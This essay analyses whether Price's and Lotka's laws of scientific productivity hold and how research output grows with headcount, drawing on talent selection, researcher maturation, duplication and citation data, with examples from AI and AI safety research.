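Similar mistakes appear elsewhere in this literature. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) states in nearly the same words that the exact inverse-square law holds, then says that Lotka's generalized law does not apply. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, which covers research on liver disease and muscle loss, reports a close fit to an exponent of 2 even though more than 85% of the authors in its data wrote only one paper. Claims that a field "follows Lotka's law" therefore need to be checked against the counts.

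The AI data probably understate how concentrated AI research is. The search would have missed papers on neural networks or computer vision that didn't mention artificial intelligence, so an author with 30 papers in those areas might appear to have only one or two. The literature was also growing so quickly that more than a fifth of the papers came from 2017 alone, and authors who started that year had little time to write a second one.

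Papers are also an incomplete record of research in companies. In a sample of the Scopus data, 1.5% of the authors who published every year worked in industry, compared with 6.5% of the other authors. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that in industry, other kinds of output matter more than publications. A company researcher who makes an important advance but rarely publishes would count for little in any of these data sets.

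### The best case for the law

Price's law is most likely to hold in small fields, where √N is a larger percentage of the authors. But the Chinese study of 968 authors shows that a small field can still fail to fit the law. Another example is the *Malaysian Journal of Computer Science*, which *A Single Journal Study* (2013) covers from 1985 to 2007. It had 424 authors, of whom 333 wrote one article and only 13 wrote five or more. Its 21 most prolific authors would have needed an average of about 23 articles each to match the combined output of the other 403.

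Counting papers over a longer period also favours the law. Suppose that a field has ten permanent researchers who each write four papers a year, and that every year 40 newcomers write one paper each and then leave. In a single year there are 50 authors and 80 papers, and the top seven authors (√50) write 28 of the papers, or 35%. Over 20 years there are 810 authors and 1,600 papers. The top 28 authors (√810) write 818 of these, or 51%, because they include the ten permanent researchers, who write 800. The law fails over one year but holds over 20, even though publication rates stay the same.

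The example works because the permanent researchers never leave. In practice, careers end and some newcomers stay. The Scopus data cover 16 years, long enough for many scientists to come and go, and the top √N still produce far less than half of the papers.

Citations come closer to fitting the law than papers do. In the Scopus data, the 1% of authors who published every year had about 20% of the authorships but about 31% of the citations, if each author gets full credit for a paper's citations. Their citation advantage came mostly from publishing more. They had 25 times as many publications each as other authors, and about 1.8 times as many citations per publication. This agrees with Price's expectation that weighting by importance would increase prolific authors' share, but the increase is modest.

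The group had a part in 87% of the most cited papers, which seems to show much greater concentration but could partly reflect long author lists. A paper with many authors is more likely to include at least one member of any group. If a fifth of all names belong to the group, a paper with ten authors chosen at random has an 89% chance of including at least one member.

The strongest evidence in favour of the law comes from finance. In *Citation patterns in the finance literature*, Chung, Cox and Mitchell (2001) counted the citations that 12,637 people received in the leading finance journals over 25 years. The top 1% received more than a third of the citations, and the top 10% received more than three-quarters. Nearly half of the people had been cited only once. √N is 112, or 0.9% of the people, so the top √N received about a third of the citations. Interpolating between the two published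 percentages suggests that half of the citations went to 300 to 400 people, about three times √N.

That comparison leaves out finance authors whom nobody cited. Adding them would not change the core, since they have no citations, but it would raise √N. If there were 100,000 finance authors altogether, √N would be 316, and the law would hold approximately. Whether the law fits citations therefore depends on how many people with no measured output belong in the headcount.

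Whether the law fits major discoveries also depends on who is counted. Judging by the Lotka exponent, Auerbach's tables of outstanding physics are no more concentrated than Lotka's list of ordinary chemistry papers. But the tables include only physicists who had made at least one such contribution. Adding physicists who had made none would increase N without changing the core, and adding enough of them would make the square-root law fit.

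## If the law held, how fast would total output grow with headcount?

Price's law describes only how a field's output is divided, so it does not determine how fast the total grows with headcount. If headcount rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and the law holds throughout, output could rise by a factor of about 1.5, 10 or 147, depending on how much the newcomers produce. People usually infer the factor of 10, which is the square root of the increase in headcount. That inference requires the further assumption that core members produce as much on average in the large field as in the small one.

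Publication counts do not fit the law, but it might still hold for some measure of research quality, which is what matters for forecasts.

### Core size and core output

Under Price's law, √N people produce half of a field's output. Half of the output is therefore √N times the average output of a core member, and the whole is twice that:

total output = 2 × √N × average output of a core member

Price's law can hold whether total output stays flat, grows more slowly than headcount, or grows in proportion to it. A field of 10,000 people has a core of 100. If the core members average 500 papers each, they write 50,000 papers, half the field's total of 100,000. When the field reaches a million people, its core has 1,000. If they still average 500 papers, the field writes a million papers, ten times as many as before. If the average has fallen to 50, the field still writes only 100,000. If it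 has risen to 5,000, the field writes ten million, a hundredfold increase that matches the growth in headcount.

If the core's average output grows as N^γ, total output grows as N^(1/2 + γ), so the growth exponent β is 1/2 + γ. β is 1/2 only if γ is zero, and the law does not restrict γ.

### A hundredfold rise in headcount

Suppose output follows the N/k ranking derived earlier. In a field of 10,000 authors, the most productive has 10,000 papers, the second has 5,000, and the last has one. The total is 10,000 × H(10,000), or about 98,000 papers, where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N.

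When the field has grown to a million people, the second author still has half as many papers as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. So Price's law still holds, at least approximately. But this pattern doesn't determine how many papers the first author has. The table shows three possibilities, with papers standing for any kind of output.

| What stays the same | Top author's output | Total output | Increase in total | Authors with 100 or more |
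|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original field of 10,000) | 10,000 | 98,000 | – | 100 |
| Each person's output | 10,000 | 144,000 | 1.5 times | 100 |
| Average output of the core | 69,000 | 1 million | 10 times | 690 |
| Least productive author's output | 1 million | 14.4 million | 147 times | 10,000 |

If each person's output is fixed and newcomers always rank below those already there, the total follows H(N), which rises only from 9.8 to 14.4 as N grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The 990,000 newcomers add 46,000 papers, or less than one for every 20 people. The core grows from 100 to 1,000, but its new members were already in the field, at ranks 101 to 1,000, and produce no more than before, so the core's average output falls from 519 papers to 75.

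Output could hardly grow more slowly than this unless some incumbents produced less than before. The top 1,000 people in the original field already write 76% of its papers, so the total must rise by a factor of at least 1.5 for their work to make up only half of the enlarged field's output. Price's 1976 wording, in which the top √N write *at least* half, has no such minimum, because the top 1,000 would still write 76% of the papers if the newcomers added nothing.

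If the core's average output is fixed, total output grows as √N. The enlarged core has 1,000 members who are as productive, on average, as the original 100. Unless the incumbents start to produce more, newcomers must fill about 850 of the places in the core. Newcomers as a whole would still average only 0.9 papers each, compared with 9.8 for incumbents.

If the least productive author's output is fixed at one paper, the k-th most productive author in a field of N has N/k papers. Someone at the top 1% mark has 100 papers in both the small field and the large one, so the newcomers are as good a mix as the incumbents. The total rises by more than a factor of 100 because a larger field also contains more extreme authors. The top author in the large field has a million papers, which is impossible for actual papers but less obviously impossible for a measure of scientific importance.

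The growth claim is about the number of people above a fixed standard, which is in the last column of the table. Depending on the row, that number stays the same, rises about sevenfold or rises a hundredfold, even though the concentration claim is true in every row.

Literal paper counts rule out the two slower possibilities, because every author has at least one paper. In a field of a million that satisfies Price's law, the 999,000 authors outside the core write at least 999,000 papers. Those papers are half of the total, so the field has at least about two million, 20 times the original 98,000. At any large size, the law requires an average of nearly two papers per author, so the number of papers cannot grow more slowly than the number of authors indefinitely. Anyone who argues for square-root growth therefore needs a measure on which most people can contribute much less than the equivalent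 of one paper.

### Output per head in Price's model

In 1976 Price calculated that output per head rises with the logarithm of the population in the limiting case of his urn model that gives the square-root law. When headcount rises a hundredfold, output per head therefore rises by 47%, and total output rises 147-fold, as in the table.

Price applied this result to citations, treating each paper as a member of the population and its publication as its first success. Each doubling of the literature should add about 0.7 references to the average paper. Since the literature doubled about every ten years, he expected reference lists to grow by one reference about every 15 years. He thought this agreed well with how rarely papers cited each other early in the twentieth century. But longer reference lists increase the total number of citations without any increase in research, so this agreement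 does not show that scientists in larger fields achieve more.

In the same paper, Price considered a collection of the million most successful items of some kind, such as the most used books in a library. Adding the next million would raise total use by only about 5%, while more than doubling the cost of managing the collection. The increase is small because the added items all come from further down an existing ranking. If the population itself doubles from one million to two million and its least successful members do as well as before, the total rises by about 110%.

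In Price's preferred version of the model, the square-root law fails. Authors in a large field average between 2 and 2.4 papers each, whatever the field's size, so output grows in proportion to headcount.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a study of programming teams, gives a more general rule. Suppose the chance that someone makes more than x contributions falls as 1/x^μ, where μ is the Lotka exponent minus one. If μ is below 1, total output grows as the 1/μ power of headcount. If μ is above 1, output grows in proportion to headcount, and if μ is exactly 1, there is also a logarithmic factor. Lotka's exponent of 1.888 for chemists gives μ = 0.888, so a hundredfold rise in headcount would multiply output by about 180. The rule assumes that newcomers' contributions follow the same distribution as everyone else's.

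Written texts offer a parallel, with each different word as an author and the length of the text as total output. The rarest words occur once however long the text is, so the minimum output per author is fixed. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) derives the number of different words from their frequencies. If the k-th most common word occurs in proportion to 1/k^1.1, a vocabulary 100 times as large requires a text about 160 times as long. The paper suggests that a stable power law in networks also requires accelerating growth, in which links increase faster than members.

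Some data on software projects also show output rising faster than the number of contributors. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) examined 164 open-source projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. In the Apache web server project, for example, it counted the active contributors in each five-day period and their changes to the code. Periods with more contributors typically had more changes per person.

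This is weak evidence about the effect of recruiting more people. An approaching release could increase both the number of contributors and how much each one does, without either increase causing the other. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* also criticizes other researchers for using only 58 projects, so the result may depend on which projects are included. The number of changes to a program is also a poor guide to how much a growing scientific field discovers.

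### Linear growth from exponential growth

People sometimes conclude from Price's law that a field's output grows linearly while its headcount grows exponentially. Stephen McAleese originally made this inference about people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. It restated Price's law as meaning that "productivity increases linearly as the number of contributors increases exponentially."

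A reader, David Perlman, replied that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential. McAleese agreed and replaced the passage. If headcount grows by 20% a year and output is proportional to its square root, output grows by about 9.5% a year, because √1.2 is about 1.095. Headcount then doubles every 3.8 years and output every 7.6 years.

Perlman's correction is right if output rises with the size of the core, but Price's law alone doesn't establish that it does. The original conclusion would be correct if each person's output were fixed and every newcomer ranked below all the incumbents. Total output would then be proportional to H(N), which is close to the logarithm of N. If headcount grew by 20% a year from 10,000, output would rise each year by about 1.9% of its initial level. After 25 years, headcount would be about 100 times as large and output 47% higher. Under square-root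 growth, output would be about ten times as high.

Price conjectured in 1965 that a field's stature grows as the logarithm of its number of authors, which would also turn exponential growth in authors into linear growth in stature. He compared this with the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which a sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, and did not derive it from the square-root law.

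Jordan Peterson makes a popular version of the mistake about companies in *The Weird Thing About Price's Law*, where he says that as a company grows, "incompetence grows exponentially, and competence grows linearly." In his examples, companies of 10, 100 and 10,000 employees have cores of 3, 10 and 100 people who do half the work. With a company of 1,000 included, the cores are 3, 10, 32 and 100, so each tenfold rise in employees multiplies the core by about three. Linear growth would add the same number each time, giving 3, 10, 17 and 24. The numbers also don't show how much work the larger company does, or that the people outside the core are incompetent.

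After dropping Price's law, McAleese used Lotka's law to estimate how output would grow. He fitted an exponent of 2.3 to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. His formula gave about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. He found that doubling the number of people with one post doubled total posts, because the formula then also doubled the number of people with two posts, three posts and so on.

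McAleese expected a fivefold rise in researchers by the end of the decade to bring a fivefold rise in posts. This assumes that a larger field would have the same mix of authors, which he could not test because his data covered a single period. If Price's law held while the field grew from 200 people to 1,000, the rise in output would depend on what stayed fixed: output could grow by a factor of 1.3 with fixed individual outputs, 2.2 with a fixed average for the core, or 6.4 with a fixed minimum. McAleese warned that more posts would not necessarily mean faster progress, which also depends on whether researchers can divide large problems into parts and work on them separately.

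### One field or many

Price's law is also hard to apply to a growing subject because it cannot hold both for similar fields and for the same fields combined. Suppose there are ten separate fields of 10,000 people each, with the same distribution of output. Under the law, the top 100 people in each field produce half of its output. If the fields are merged, those 1,000 people still produce half of the total, but the law requires the top √100,000, or about 316, to produce that much. If each field follows the N/k ranking, the top 316 people in the merged field write only about 41% of the papers.

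*Price's law is not intensive* compares merging ten fields with connecting ten identical vessels of gas at the same pressure. The volume and energy rise tenfold, but the pressure stays the same. The core's percentage of authors should likewise stay at 1% when the fields merge, but under Price's law it falls to 0.32%. The post also points out that any core percentage fits the law if we can choose the size of the field. For example, under the distribution in which 20% of people produce 80% of the output, about 0.7% produce half, which fits the law if the field has about 23,000 people.

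The objection is weaker when the fields differ greatly in productivity. If one of the ten produced nearly all the output, its 100 core members would produce almost half of the merged total, and the merged core would have fewer than 316 members. Some intermediate mixture of fields would satisfy the law exactly, but only by coincidence.

Cities present a similar problem. Under Zipf's law, a country's largest city has about twice the population of its second largest. If two similar countries are combined, the two largest cities are about equal in size, which breaks the pattern. *Dynamical approach to Zipf's law* (2019) notes that Zipf's law holds for cities within a single country but not across larger groups of countries.

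Price also suggested that science might consist of "some hundreds of nearly autonomous subfields" rather than one system. Papers in the 1970s averaged about ten references to other journal articles, which in his model corresponds to a network of about 34,000 papers. He put the actual literature at about seven million papers, enough for some 200 networks of that size. The most cited paper was also cited by far fewer papers than the model predicted. He thought missing citations could be another explanation.

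For AI, the choice of field boundary can make a large difference. In a 2023 comment, McAleese used Price's law to suggest that 20 of about 400 AI safety researchers might make half of that field's contributions. Suppose we instead count the 400 as part of a wider AI field with 100,000 other researchers, a round number based on an estimate that McAleese cites but considers too high. Adding them raises the square root of the headcount, and so the number of people predicted to make half the contributions, from 316.2 to 316.9.

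The boundary also affects the growth exponent. Suppose output within each specialty grows as the square root of its headcount, and AI's total headcount grows a hundredfold. If all the newcomers join existing specialties in proportion to their size, total output rises tenfold. If they form new specialties just like the old ones, it rises a hundredfold. If there are ten times as many specialties and each is ten times as large, output per specialty rises by a factor of 3.2 and the total by a factor of 32, so β is 3/4. The same square-root rule therefore gives a growth exponent anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

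Data can partly settle whether specialties grow larger or more numerous. In 1965 Price described clusters of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two, whose papers cited each other heavily and had weaker links to other clusters. If clusters stay that size as a science expands, growth mainly creates new ones, and output can keep pace with headcount even if Price's law holds within every cluster. But this calculation weights new and old specialties equally. If the most important problems remain in a few old specialties and most newcomers work elsewhere, quality-weighted effort grows more slowly than the number of specialties.

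## Why might the number of strong researchers grow more slowly than the workforce?

Strong researchers will become a smaller share of a field if it hires the most able candidates first and then grows faster than the pool it hires from. One economic estimate is that this effect roughly halved the average ability of American researchers between 1960 and 2021. Inexperience and duplicated work can also hold back output as a field grows, even if new recruits are as able as earlier ones. But growth does not have to lower quality, because a field that becomes better paid or more prestigious can attract better recruits.

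### Selection from a limited pool

Suppose a field hires from a pool of M candidates, always choosing the ablest of those who remain. A person's talent is the amount they contribute in a year. The least able candidate has a talent of 1, and the share of candidates with talent above x falls as 1/x^a, where a is greater than 1. The k-th ablest candidate then has a talent of (M/k)^(1/a). Adding this up over the N people hired gives the field's quality-weighted effort, which is roughly proportional to M^(1/a) × N^(1−1/a).

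If the pool is fixed, the growth exponent β is 1 − 1/a, so a = 2 gives square-root growth. With a = 2 and a pool of a million, the 10,000th ablest candidate has a talent of 10 and the 40,000th has a talent of 5. A field that hires the top 10,000 gets about 200,000 units of effort, an average of 20 each. If it expands to 40,000 people, effort only doubles, to about 400,000, and the average falls to 10. If a strong researcher is someone with a talent of at least 10, the field had already hired all 10,000 of them before it expanded, so their number does not grow.

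This route to square-root growth contradicts the concentration claim. If output is proportional to talent, *a* equals the Lotka exponent minus one. Setting *a* = 2 therefore gives a Lotka exponent of 3, which is too high for Price's law to hold. The table compares growth and concentration for several values of *a*.

| Exponent a | β with a fixed pool | Share of the top 100 out of 10,000 | Core of a field of 10,000 |
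|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (logarithmic growth) | 53% | 0.75% |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5% | 35% |

The concentration claim holds only if *a* is close to 1, but then effort grows only as the logarithm of headcount. So in this model, evidence for Price's law would be evidence against square-root growth. The two are compatible only if output is more concentrated than talent, for example because early luck compounds, as it does in Price's urns.

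The pool can also grow. With a = 2, effort is proportional to √(M × N), where M is the size of the pool and N is headcount. If the pool grows by 10% a year and headcount by 20%, effort grows by about 15% a year, because √(1.10 × 1.20) is about 1.15. The growth exponent β is then about 0.76, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pool. If the pool grows as fast as headcount, average talent stays the same and β is 1.

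Talent may not follow a power law. The blog Nintil describes a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that publications and patents at two American laboratories followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. With lognormal talent, β falls as the field employs more of its pool. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of talent is 1, β is about 0.73 when the field employs 0.1% of the pool, 0.67 at 1% and 0.56 at 10%. A small field can thus expand with little loss of quality at first, but the loss increases as it grows.

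As long as recruits don't change what existing researchers contribute, β at any moment equals the average contribution of the newest recruits divided by that of existing researchers. Square-root growth, where β is 1/2, therefore requires recruits who are on average half as good as existing researchers. This is the case in the example with a = 2, where the 40,000th researcher has a talent of 5 and the average is 10. If half of the new recruits were instead as good as the average existing researcher, β would be 3/4.

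How far recruits fall below the average depends partly on how well a field can identify talent. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* found that the MIT economics admissions committee's rankings of applicants strongly predicted their long-run research success. Some sorting by ability is therefore possible before people start their PhDs.

The same study suggests that training matters as well as selection. Graduates of the top eight American economics programs produced 60–75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American programs. If a field grows but its best programs do not, more of its recruits will train elsewhere and may contribute less, even if they are just as able.

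### Estimates of self-selection into research

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how much the average ability of American researchers fell as research expanded. It defines researchers as scientists and engineers with a college degree whose main work is research or development. Their number rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

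Ekerdt and Wu could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from earnings. They used a Roy model, in which people choose the work that suits them best given their abilities and what each job offers. They assumed that people who switch between research and other work are close to indifferent between the two. If those who switch earn less than other researchers, the marginal researcher is probably less able than the average one.

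In surveys from 2010 to 2015, researchers who later left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed. Graduates in other work who later moved into research earned about 20% more than those who did not. People on the boundary between research and other work therefore had below-average earnings for researchers but above-average earnings for other graduates.

Ekerdt and Wu used the spread of earnings to extend the estimate back to 1960. If the most able people go to college first, expanding college adds people of lower ability and makes graduates more unequal in ability. Earnings did become more unequal among both researchers and other graduates as the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%.

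In the model, this happens because researchers' average ability falls by 49%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. Similarly, in the simple power-law model with a = 2, the average talent of the top 37% of people is about 47% lower than that of the top 10.5%.

If headcount rose sixfold while average ability halved, quality-weighted effort roughly tripled, which implies a β of about 0.63. The paper's growth calculations use a lower growth rate for researchers, 2.6% a year, which gives a β of about 0.55. Both values are close to square-root growth (β = 0.5), but they apply only to this period. The labour force was also growing, and in the model average ability does not fall when research takes a constant share of the labour force.

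The estimate is also hard to apply to a single field such as AI, which can recruit people who already have degrees. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, research ability and ability in other graduate work have a correlation of 0.96, so drawing more graduates into research lowers researchers' average ability only slightly. Research took a smaller share of graduates in 2017 than in 1960, which slightly raised that average. But a model of average earnings is a poor guide to the rare people who make major discoveries, and a field could run short of them much sooner.

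In a July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall in ability at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Adjusting earnings for sex, race and Hispanic origin barely changed the result. They also compared the test scores of two generations of young Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later generation, while everyone else's scores did not change in this way.

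Patent data give weaker support. After an adjustment for the year of the patent, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this gap might reflect experience instead of ability, because in any given year later starters have had less time to learn. They also cite research by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially when the country expanded its doctoral programs after 2002.

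The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that selection caused the entire increase in the spread of graduates' earnings. Technology or changes in how employers set pay could also have contributed. According to the supplement, if selection caused only 90% of the increase, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller, or roughly 45% instead of 52.6%.

Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that the wage premium for college graduates would have been 32% higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000, close to Carneiro and Lee's earlier estimate of about 30%. This agreement is reassuring, but it concerns graduates in general and does not establish that earnings are a good measure of research ability. A scientist's pay may be only a small part of the value of a discovery that other people can use for free.

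### The time researchers need to mature

A fast-growing field also has many inexperienced people. Porby, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* that a field's leading researchers contribute much more insight than newer ones, and that newcomers need a long time to reach that level. A simple model of this delay makes output proportional to the headcount several years earlier.

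Suppose researchers need five years to mature, headcount grows by 20% a year, and nobody leaves. Only people who were already in the field five years ago are mature, and they make up 1/1.2⁵, or about 40%, of today's workforce. At 5% growth they would make up 78%. If an immature researcher contributes a quarter as much as a mature one, the average contribution per researcher is about a third lower at 20% growth than at 5%.

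The training period lowers the level of research effort but not its growth rate. As long as headcount grows by 20% a year, mature researchers stay at 40% of the total, so their number also grows by 20% a year and β is 1. Their number would grow permanently more slowly than headcount only if the training period kept getting longer or headcount growth kept speeding up.

When headcount starts growing faster, the mature group temporarily lags behind. Suppose growth in headcount jumps from 5% to 20% a year. For the next five years, the people reaching maturity are those who joined before the jump, so the mature group still grows by only 5% a year. In that time, headcount rises by a factor of 2.5 and the mature group by a factor of 1.3, which implies a β of about 0.27. The mature group's growth rate then catches up with that of headcount.

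Someone looking only at those five years could therefore mistake a delay for a shortage of talent. If headcount growth later fell back to 5%, they could make the opposite mistake, because the mature group would keep growing by 20% a year for another five years.

Experienced researchers may be better on average than newcomers partly because weaker ones have left. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades. According to SciTechDaily, they found that the least innovative young scientists tended to stop publishing, while the most productive continued for 20 or 30 years. A fast-growing field has many recent entrants, including weaker researchers who have not yet left, so the average researcher is weaker even if each new cohort is as good as the last.

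The same research suggests that experience does not always help. The average researcher's late-career articles received one-half to two-thirds fewer citations than their early ones. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes studies in which older scientists were better at combining existing ideas but less likely to produce disruptive breakthroughs. A young workforce could therefore be an advantage for some kinds of research, and the five-year model, in which people only improve with time, would overstate the drawbacks of rapid growth.

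### Duplicated work

Economists who study growth often assume that N researchers provide an effective research input of N^λ, where λ is less than 1, because researchers repeat one another's work. If λ is 1/2, a hundredfold rise in headcount increases effective input only tenfold, even if the new researchers are as able as the old ones.

Suppose a field has 1,000 promising problems, each of which needs solving only once, and every researcher picks one at random without knowing what others have picked. A hundred researchers will cover about 95 problems, 1,000 will cover about 632, and 10,000 will cover nearly all of them. The first tenfold rise in headcount multiplies output by 6.6, a λ of about 0.8. The second raises output by only 58%, a λ of about 0.2. A constant λ is therefore only an approximation. If new problems appear as fast as new researchers, duplication per person does not rise.

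Duplication lowers quality-weighted effort if the weights measure discoveries, because someone who independently solves a problem that a colleague has already solved gets a lower weight. The result looks the same as a fall in ability. If the weights measure ability instead, duplication leaves effort unchanged but reduces what it produces.

Data on output alone cannot separate duplication from falling ability. If ability-weighted effort grows as N^β, where N is headcount, and output grows as that effort to the power λ, then output grows as N^(βλ). Suppose headcount rises a hundredfold and output tenfold, so βλ is 1/2. Average ability might have fallen enough to make β 1/2, with no duplication (λ = 1). Or recruits might be as good as ever (β = 1), with enough duplication to make λ 1/2. A β of 3/4 and a λ of 2/3 fit equally well.

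Discoveries may also become harder to make as a field advances. Growth models represent this by multiplying research input by A^φ, where A is the stock of knowledge. A negative φ means past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu calculated φ for an economy whose productivity grows by 1.5% a year. They got −0.72 when they treated all researchers as equally able and 0.07 when they accounted for the fall in ability. With this correction, past discoveries no longer appeared to make new ones harder to find, and the long-run growth rate predicted by one standard model rose from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, assuming 1% population growth.

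Ekerdt and Wu explain how other evidence can distinguish selection from duplication. In their model, the effect of selection depends on the *share* of the labour force in research, while duplication depends on the *number* of researchers. If a country's population and its researchers both double, average ability stays the same, but twice as many people might repeat one another's work. Only selection changes how unequal researchers' earnings are, so earnings can help identify a fall in average ability, although they do not give the value of λ.

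A large literature may also slow progress. According to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed ten broad fields and concluded that researchers find it harder to recognize innovative work as a field publishes more papers. They suggest that overloaded readers compare new papers with established ideas instead of judging each on its merits. Good work could then have less influence in a larger field, even if nobody duplicated it and researchers were as able as before.

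What a field could do about slow progress depends on the cause. Better coordination would reduce duplication, and better ways of finding important papers would reduce crowding, but neither would help much if the problem were a lack of able recruits.

### Forces that raise the quality of recruits

In the selection model, the pool contains everyone who might join, ranked by ability. In practice, many of the most able people prefer other careers, and a field can attract more of them by becoming more rewarding. In a 1972 study that Nintil quotes, Cole and Cole wrote that how well an occupation attracts high-level recruits depends largely on its prestige, working conditions and perceived opportunities. They suggested that the biggest problem in recruiting scientists at the time might be the belief that there were few jobs for new PhDs.

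Growth that creates good jobs may enlarge the pool of candidates. With a = 2, suppose headcount rises fourfold while the number of willing candidates rises ninefold, with the same spread of talent as before. Effort then rises sixfold (√(4 × 9) = 6), so the average researcher contributes 50% more and β is about 1.3. Pay and prestige in AI rose along with headcount after 2012, so the field may not have followed the fixed-pool model.

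Higher pay also attracts weaker candidates, but that does no harm if employers can tell them from strong ones. Better selection can raise average quality even if the pool stays the same, by bringing in strong candidates whom the field previously overlooked. If employers choose badly, more applicants may bring little benefit.

New countries can add whole pools of candidates. Suppose one country employs the 10,000 most able of its million candidates as researchers. If it doubles that number from the same pool, the model with a = 2 predicts a 41% rise in effort. If instead a second country with the same distribution of talent trains and employs its own top 10,000, effort doubles.

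Immigration can have a similar effect on research within one country. Foreign-born workers rose from about 6% of the American labour force in 1970 to 18% in 2021, and foreign-born graduates were more likely than other graduates to become researchers. Ekerdt and Wu's main estimate is that researchers' average ability fell by 37.6% over this period, assuming that immigrants and other workers have the same distribution of ability. When they instead attributed all differences in pay and career choice between the two groups to ability, the estimated fall was 31.7%.

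They regard 31.7% as a bound, because the calculation implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than about 95% of American-born workers. Immigration on this scale would therefore have offset only a small part of the decline, though a single field that recruits worldwide could benefit more than American research as a whole.

A growing field can also take established researchers from other subjects. A physicist or mathematician who moves into AI has already learned how to do research and has a record that employers can examine. These recruits may mature faster than new graduates, and if they are better than the average AI researcher, they push β above 1. This supply can run out once most of those willing to move have moved. It also adds less to science as a whole than to AI, because the other subjects lose these researchers.

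## Did strong scientists become rarer when science expanded?

The most direct test did not support the claim that strong scientists become rarer as science expands. When American physics departments hired many more people in the early 1960s and then many fewer, about the same share of each year's recruits produced work that other physicists cited. But being cited is a low standard, so the study doesn't show whether the number of outstanding physicists also kept pace with hiring. Economists have found that progress now takes many more researchers than it once did, but weaker recruits are only one of several possible causes.

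### How the definition of an elite decides the answer

Some definitions of an elite fix its growth rate regardless of how many strong scientists there are. No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize in science, so the number of laureates cannot keep up with a growing field. The most cited 1% of scientists always grows at the same rate as the field. The table shows how the size of different elites changes when a field grows from 10,000 people to a million.

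| Elite | Field of 10,000 | Field of 1,000,000 | Growth exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of ten annual prizes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Most productive √N | 100 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| Most cited 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| People above a fixed standard | 100 | unknown | unknown |

Only a fixed standard can test the growth claim, because it is the only definition that leaves the result open.

Citation counts are hard to use as a fixed standard because they rise when reference lists lengthen. Suppose every paper cites 20 papers from the year before. If the literature grows by 10% a year, the average paper receives 22 citations. If reference lists then lengthen to 30 papers, the average rises to 33, although the research is no better. *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) found a striking rise in citations per paper from the end of the 1960s in every area except the humanities. A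 threshold of 40 citations therefore became easier to reach, which would make strong researchers appear to multiply faster than they did.

The usual correction is to rank each paper by citations against others from the same field and year. This removes the inflation, but the number of papers in the top 1% then grows as fast as the literature by definition, so the corrected figures cannot be used to test the growth claim.

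Citations can also be biased the other way, making strong researchers look rarer than they are. Chu and Evans concluded, in the study that Physics Today describes, that researchers in larger fields find it harder to recognize innovative work. If so, equally good scientists may collect fewer citations as their field grows, and fewer of them would pass a fixed citation threshold.

Experts can compare discoveries from different periods without counting citations. The British website UnHerd (2018) describes a survey in which 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries that had won the Nobel Prize. The physicists rated the period between the world wars highest, when, in Paul Dirac's words, "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries." Ratings were high again in the 1960s and then declined. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine showed much less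 sign of a recent decline, but no acceleration, despite a huge increase in the resources devoted to science.

These surveys are weak evidence of how many strong scientists there are, because they include only prizewinners. If a field grows tenfold with the same mix of talent, it should make about ten times as many discoveries of prizewinning quality, but the Nobel committee still rewards only a few each year. The winners should be better than before, though perhaps only slightly. On a bell curve, the top person in 1,000 is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average and the top person in 10,000 is about 3.7, a difference that judges could easily miss.

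### Whom physicists cite

In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972) suggested that science might not need so many scientists. They questioned the view, held by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and others, that large numbers of average scientists contribute substantially to progress. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 American university physicists and looked at whose work it cited. Physicists at the top nine departments made up 21% of the profession but received 60% of the citations. Physicists with at least one honorific award made up 26% of the profession and received 70% of the citations.

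The Coles found that minor papers also relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. *A contribution to the dispute on the Ortega hypothesis* (Kretschmer and Müller, 1990) reports that later studies of criminology and American sociology reached the same result. A study of Dutch physicists found a similar tendency, but its author did not think it strong enough to reject Ortega's view completely.

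The Coles tentatively concluded from these data that having fewer scientists might not slow scientific progress. They recognized that 15–20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but they thought many other people could have done that work. They also believed that departments could identify promising applicants. They worried most that a smaller profession might lead some very bright people to choose other careers.

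The Coles' citation data describe concentration at one time, so they cannot show what happens when the number of physicists changes. The effect of a cut also depends on who leaves. Losing half of all physicists at random would mean losing half of the award winners too, while losing only physicists whom nobody cited would remove none of the work in the Coles' data.

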